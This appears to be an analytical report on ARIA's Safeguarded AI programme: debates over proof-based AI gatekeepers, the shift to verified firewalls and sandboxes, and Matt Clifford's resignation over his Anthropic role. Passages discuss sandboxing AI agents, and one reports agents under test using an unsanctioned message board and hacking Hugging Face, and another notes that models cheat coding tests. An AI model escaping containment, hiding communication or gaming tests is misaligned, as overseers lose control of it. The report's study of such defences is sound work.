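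Dickson made the same point using the example of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the rover on Mars. The verification could rule out certain bugs in the computer's design, but it didn't guarantee anything about the landing itself. Dickson also thought supporters of the approach were promising a zero failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on Safeguarded AI, replied that they weren't, since a specification can allow for some probability of harm.

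Ammann's main reply was that a model can be accurate without being exact. Nobody has to predict the wind if they can be sure that wind power won't fall by more than 200 megawatts in five minutes. This is right, but reserve power costs money, and if nervous experts raise the limit to 1,000 megawatts, the controller has to hold so much in reserve that it may do no better than today's system. Hatfield-Dodds thought it "risible" to claim that cautious models could be both sound and informative enough to be useful. That seems too harsh for a grid, because engineers know a great deal about how grids behave.

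Dalrymple and colleagues also pointed out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. Under their formula, if there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each hour that the grid model is wrong, the chance that it stays right for a whole year is about 42% (0.9999 to the power of 8,760). The proof's one-in-a-million figure hardly matters by comparison. A wrong model would not necessarily cause a blackout, but in more than half of all years the operator would at some point be relying on the monitor and the backup instead of the proof.

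Hatfield-Dodds said that such monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it is a little unfair to the proposal, since the guarantee was always conditional on the model and the monitor checks that condition.

Relying on human auditors is also in tension with Dalrymple's original premise that AI might exploit situations beyond human understanding, because the auditors might not notice that those situations are missing from the model. Ammann partly accepted this by limiting the approach to AI that is not yet capable enough to discover and exploit new physics. A gatekeeper also helps by restricting what the AI can do. An AI that can only adjust batteries and gas plants has far fewer ways to do something unexpected than one with internet access.

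### Human harm and living things

A perfect model of the grid wouldn't help much if the specification left something out. If it covered frequency and line loads but not hospitals, the controller could keep the frequency steady by cutting power to a hospital, and the proof would still be valid.

Engineers can add hospitals to the list, but "harm" in general is much harder to define. The programme thesis suggested formally defining it as an injury that would not have happened had the AI done nothing. Applying this definition requires modelling what would have happened otherwise and deciding what counts as an injury. Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that easier stand-ins for harm tend to break down once a capable system optimises for them.

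Ammann replied that a specification only has to define which states are acceptable in one setting, not capture everything people value, and that AI can help by finding cases the specification's writers overlooked. This approach works well enough for a grid. She conceded that it wouldn't work for problems that depend on what particular people do, or for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

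The two sides disagree most about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed AI that could verify that a DNA sequence's risk was below a set limit before a machine made the sequence. Dickson thought this would require simulating a virus in a whole human body over a period of years, when a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann suggested a simpler check of whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, since otherwise it couldn't infect anyone.

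Her shortcut is far easier than simulating a body, but she acknowledged that it would also block some useful gene therapies and that even this was beyond current abilities. The shortcut also wouldn't catch a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin. Her co-author Steve Omohundro preferred to let machines make only sequences that a biosafety board had already approved. His approach requires almost no modelling of biology, but it would slow research on anything new.

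These concessions make the proposal narrower than Dalrymple's original. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed systems to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show why it matters. This is the most serious objection, because people mostly use advanced AI for open-ended work. Ammann answered that many narrow applications could add up to a lot, especially if they protected critical infrastructure. She is probably right, but this makes Safeguarded AI a way to protect some important systems from AI, and leaves other people to solve the general problem of making AI safe.

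A theoretical result from 2026 suggests that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan showed that, under strict definitions, an AI system that never makes a false claim and is trusted never to make one can't always match human ability. A gatekeeper doesn't always match it because it blocks anything it can't verify, including some actions a human expert could see were safe.

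Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. He has been right about the proofs. Ammann reported in early 2025 that AI's success rate on one set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI has improved greatly since. There is much less evidence on modelling, though the SAILS team's 80 interviews suggest that much of that work still depends on asking people how their industry operates.

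Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" in early 2025 and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that this was unfair less than a year after the paper came out, while ARIA was funding projects to test the approach. The reply was reasonable at the time. Almost two years later, no Safeguarded AI team is known to have shown a gatekeeper running a real physical system, and ARIA has dropped the second round of applications funding that was meant to produce such a demonstration.

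## 2025–26: Safeguarded AI changes course and Clifford leaves

In autumn 2025 Dalrymple was close to choosing the organisation that would receive £18 million for Safeguarded AI's machine-learning work. With applications about to close, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no one. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple told ARIA in November that it hadn't occurred to him that they could. He quickly agreed, and Gur, then still chief executive, approved it on a call. He does not mention Clifford or the board in his account, which fits their rule of leaving individual programmes alone.

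Dalrymple now expected general-purpose AI to soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, without ARIA's help. Each of the last four or five leading models had done better than he expected, both in his own judgement and in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. ARIA moved the money into tooling.

This was probably right. A non-profit with £18 million had little chance of outdoing companies that spend billions on training, and general models have kept improving quickly. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026 cites Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks.

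The original plan was to keep the machine-learning methods secret in case someone misused them, but Dalrymple now hopes AI companies will train their models on ARIA's open-source tools. A model that learns to write code by passing tests can cheat by handling only those tests. A proof checker is much harder to fool because a proof has to cover every case. Companies may get AI that writes code more reliably this way, but they may also get more capable AI, which is a drawback for a safety programme.

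Ammann's thesis gives a second reason, which Dalrymple had not mentioned in November. She wrote that timely international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. She did not say what had changed. But the plan depended on rivals agreeing before dangerous AI was widely available, and ARIA admits on its programme page that fast progress had falsified the "hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do harm as well as good, for example by finding security holes that a defender could fix or an attacker could use. Public bodies rarely admit that their assumptions were false, and ARIA deserves some credit for doing so.

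### From power grids to software

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications. Nine teams had won first-phase funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let the teams finish their projects and said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

The physical trials were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. That demonstration was less useful once companies were releasing dangerous capabilities anyway. This doesn't fully explain the cancellation, because a proven grid controller would still have been worth having for the money it could save. Dalrymple's argument about speed explains more. He thought AI would change society sooner than he had planned for, and engineers can test and fix software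 much faster than power stations.

The switch also avoids the hardest objection to the original design, that nobody can write a good enough model of the physical world. With software, most of what engineers have to model is the program, and they have its exact text. The drawback is that the programme's researchers may now never find out whether the objection was right.

By May 2026 Dalrymple had become a technical adviser, and Ammann had succeeded him as programme director. ARIA said the move was his decision and that Ammann had already been running the programme alongside him. The existing tooling contracts did not change.

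Kathleen Fisher, who succeeded Gur as chief executive, had led the best-known precedent for the new plan, a DARPA programme called HACMS. It produced formally verified software that withstood expert attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Clifford appointed Fisher, which is one way he could have influenced Safeguarded AI. But there is no public evidence that she pushed for the change, and Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall in November 2025, before she started.

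### How a proof could protect a firewall

Ammann's thesis starts from the problem that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, now write software far faster than people can review it. She wants the agents to write a proof along with the software.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall, which decides what messages may enter a network. Connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

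Suppose a firewall sets aside 1,500 bytes of memory for each incoming message. Each message includes a stated length, and the firewall copies that many bytes. If an attacker sends a message with a stated length of 5,000 bytes and the firewall doesn't check the length, it will overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, a classic way to take control of a computer. Testers might never try such a message, because there are 2 to the power of 12,000 possible messages of 1,500 bytes alone.

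With a proof, the work would go like this:

1. People and AI agents write the specification together. One line might require that no message can ever make the firewall write outside its allotted memory.
2. The agents write the firewall and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small checking program goes through the proof. If the firewall copies a message without first comparing its length with 1,500, the proof fails at that step, because the length could be greater.
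4. The agents add the missing comparison and try again.

As with the grid controller in the original design, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

People have been able to do this for years, but it takes an enormous amount of work. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals cites seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or about a line and a half per person per working day. AI could greatly reduce that work. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf AI models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, but only 27% in another, Lean. Those tasks were much smaller than a real firewall, but models have improved a lot since.

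ARIA's toolkit is supposed to let large numbers of agents work on the same proof. A shared database could reject any new piece of a program that lacks a valid proof. Each agent would work on its own copy and merge its results later, and adding one piece would not require rechecking everything else. People would spend their time on the specification and its assumptions, where mistakes could still get through, and the software would point out unusual cases to them.

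The toolkit is also meant to cover physical systems eventually, so the theorists are developing a common mathematical language for software, probability and physics. Ammann compares their most ambitious goal to the relational model of 1970, the basis of most business databases today. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the theory projects as closed by late September 2026. Two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, had published a paper in April on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system. But in May Ammann's thesis still described the common language as something to deliver.

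### Eight cybersecurity projects

ARIA opened the cybersecurity call in May 2026 with £20 million, expecting to choose three to six teams and a separate group of attackers. It has since announced eight projects sharing £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Other teams can still apply, and ARIA reviews proposals every quarter.

The call is for small teams, typically of two to four people, that work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify something for six weeks. An independent red team, which can watch their work throughout, then has a week to break it. In the final week the builders study the red team's report and agree on their next target with ARIA. This is a good arrangement because a successful attack on verified software would show what the specification had missed.

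Computing could take up roughly half of a typical grant. ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for it, and about eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, for a total of up to about £1.6 million. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* encourages teams to use whatever AI they can get, so a sizeable share of this public money may go to AI companies.

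Containing AI agents is the closest of ARIA's announced targets to the programme's original aim. An agent usually runs inside a sandbox, software that limits which files it can open and which computers it can contact. A team might specify that an agent can send data out only through one monitored connection. It would then have to prove that no sequence of commands gets around this, including sequences that no human would think of. Dalrymple's original worry about testing applies here, and a proof is a good answer to it because a computer accepts a precisely defined set of commands.

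Such a proof would stop an agent from escaping through a bug in the sandbox, but not from misusing the connection it is allowed to have. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Onwurah recounted in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). If a specification had allowed the agents to use some shared service, a verified sandbox would not have stopped them from passing messages through it.

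ARIA accepts that specifications can be incomplete. Correct source code can also become vulnerable when a compiler translates it into machine instructions, and the hardware may have flaws. ARIA wants to extend proofs to the machine instructions and hardware, but says this is not yet feasible with existing tools.

Proofs also wouldn't stop an attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks make up 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, and that a robust defence against them would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It reaches the second figure partly by projecting that cybercrime cost £10 trillion in 2025, which is hard to believe because it would be more than a tenth of the world's economic output. But even if the true benefit were a thousand times smaller, it would still be £1 billion a year, and £22 million would be a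 small price for a decent chance of getting it.

The first cycle would have ended in late October for any team that started on 1 September. No results are known yet. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has left open whether to hold another applications call before then.

A successful project would guarantee that a particular firewall or sandbox meets its specification, but would guarantee nothing about the AI models that companies release. Dalrymple originally wanted a gatekeeper between powerful AI and the world. ARIA now assumes that powerful AI is already out in the world, and is trying to strengthen the systems that such AI might attack. ARIA is far more likely to achieve this much narrower goal.

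### Clifford joins Anthropic

On 31 July 2026 government officials learned that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic. They assessed the conflict of interest and in August agreed to safeguards that would let him do both jobs. He would stay out of ARIA decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not let Anthropic gain from what he learned at ARIA. Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, later set out these events in a letter to Onwurah.

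Clifford's new job became public on 2 September. He would be Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He wrote that decisions about AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor", and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish to have a say in how their societies use AI. Anthropic said his work with governments would not conflict with his work at ARIA, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*.

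Onwurah disagreed. On 4 September she wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, that keeping both jobs created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed it, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person leave the room.

On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign, and he announced the decision the next day. He said he did not want the Anthropic job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). At the request of Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement.

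According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the Guardian reported that MPs had forced Clifford out. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, but before the criticism began he had planned to stay, so he very likely would not have left without it.

### The safeguards and the critics

McDonald's letter of 18 September listed further safeguards for the two months that Clifford had left:

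- Clifford would stay out of discussions and decisions affecting the AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He would not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA would avoid sharing sensitive information about the company or the sector inappropriately.
- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic.
- Clifford would not use his position as chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
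- He would raise any public position taken by Anthropic that seemed to conflict with his duties at ARIA.

ARIA also had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was using these safeguards. McDonald was confident in them, but they make the August arrangement look weak. Clifford's term was due to run until 2030, and it is hard to see why two months needed more protections when officials had accepted fewer for four years.

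The critics worried most about access to confidential information. Tom Darling (2026) argued in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that an Anthropic executive should not see confidential details of British companies his employer might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, including a biotechnology firm for a reported $400 million. Darling also objected that British AI companies would now compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who knew every senior politician and official who mattered, and who had gained that access as the companies' champion.

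The first objection is right in principle, though the board's distance from individual projects probably limited what Clifford saw. Staying out of meetings stops a chair from influencing decisions, but he still knows what he learned before, even if he resigns. The second objection is about his years as a government adviser more than his job at ARIA, and would apply even if he had resigned before joining Anthropic.

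None of the letters or reports ties the conflict to Safeguarded AI in particular. Onwurah wrote about ARIA's AI research in general, and McDonald did not mention the programme. However, Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity teams may spend their computing budgets on Anthropic's models, and Dalrymple hopes that companies like Anthropic will train on the programme's tools. ARIA also had a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to Stan, who cited the news site Sifted. There is no evidence that Clifford influenced any of this. But ARIA does so much AI research that a chair with a stake in Anthropic's success would often have had to leave the room.

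In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked Reynolds to publish the government's assessment of the conflict. He wanted an answer by 11 September, but none is public. McDonald's letter to Onwurah summarised the August safeguards but did not include the assessment behind them. McDonald also wrote that the AI minister would answer Onwurah's questions about AI safety separately, but that reply has not appeared either. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne about AI regulation on 23 September and did not mention Clifford.

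Clifford's interim service was due to end on 6 November. By early December the government was not known to have announced who would chair ARIA next.
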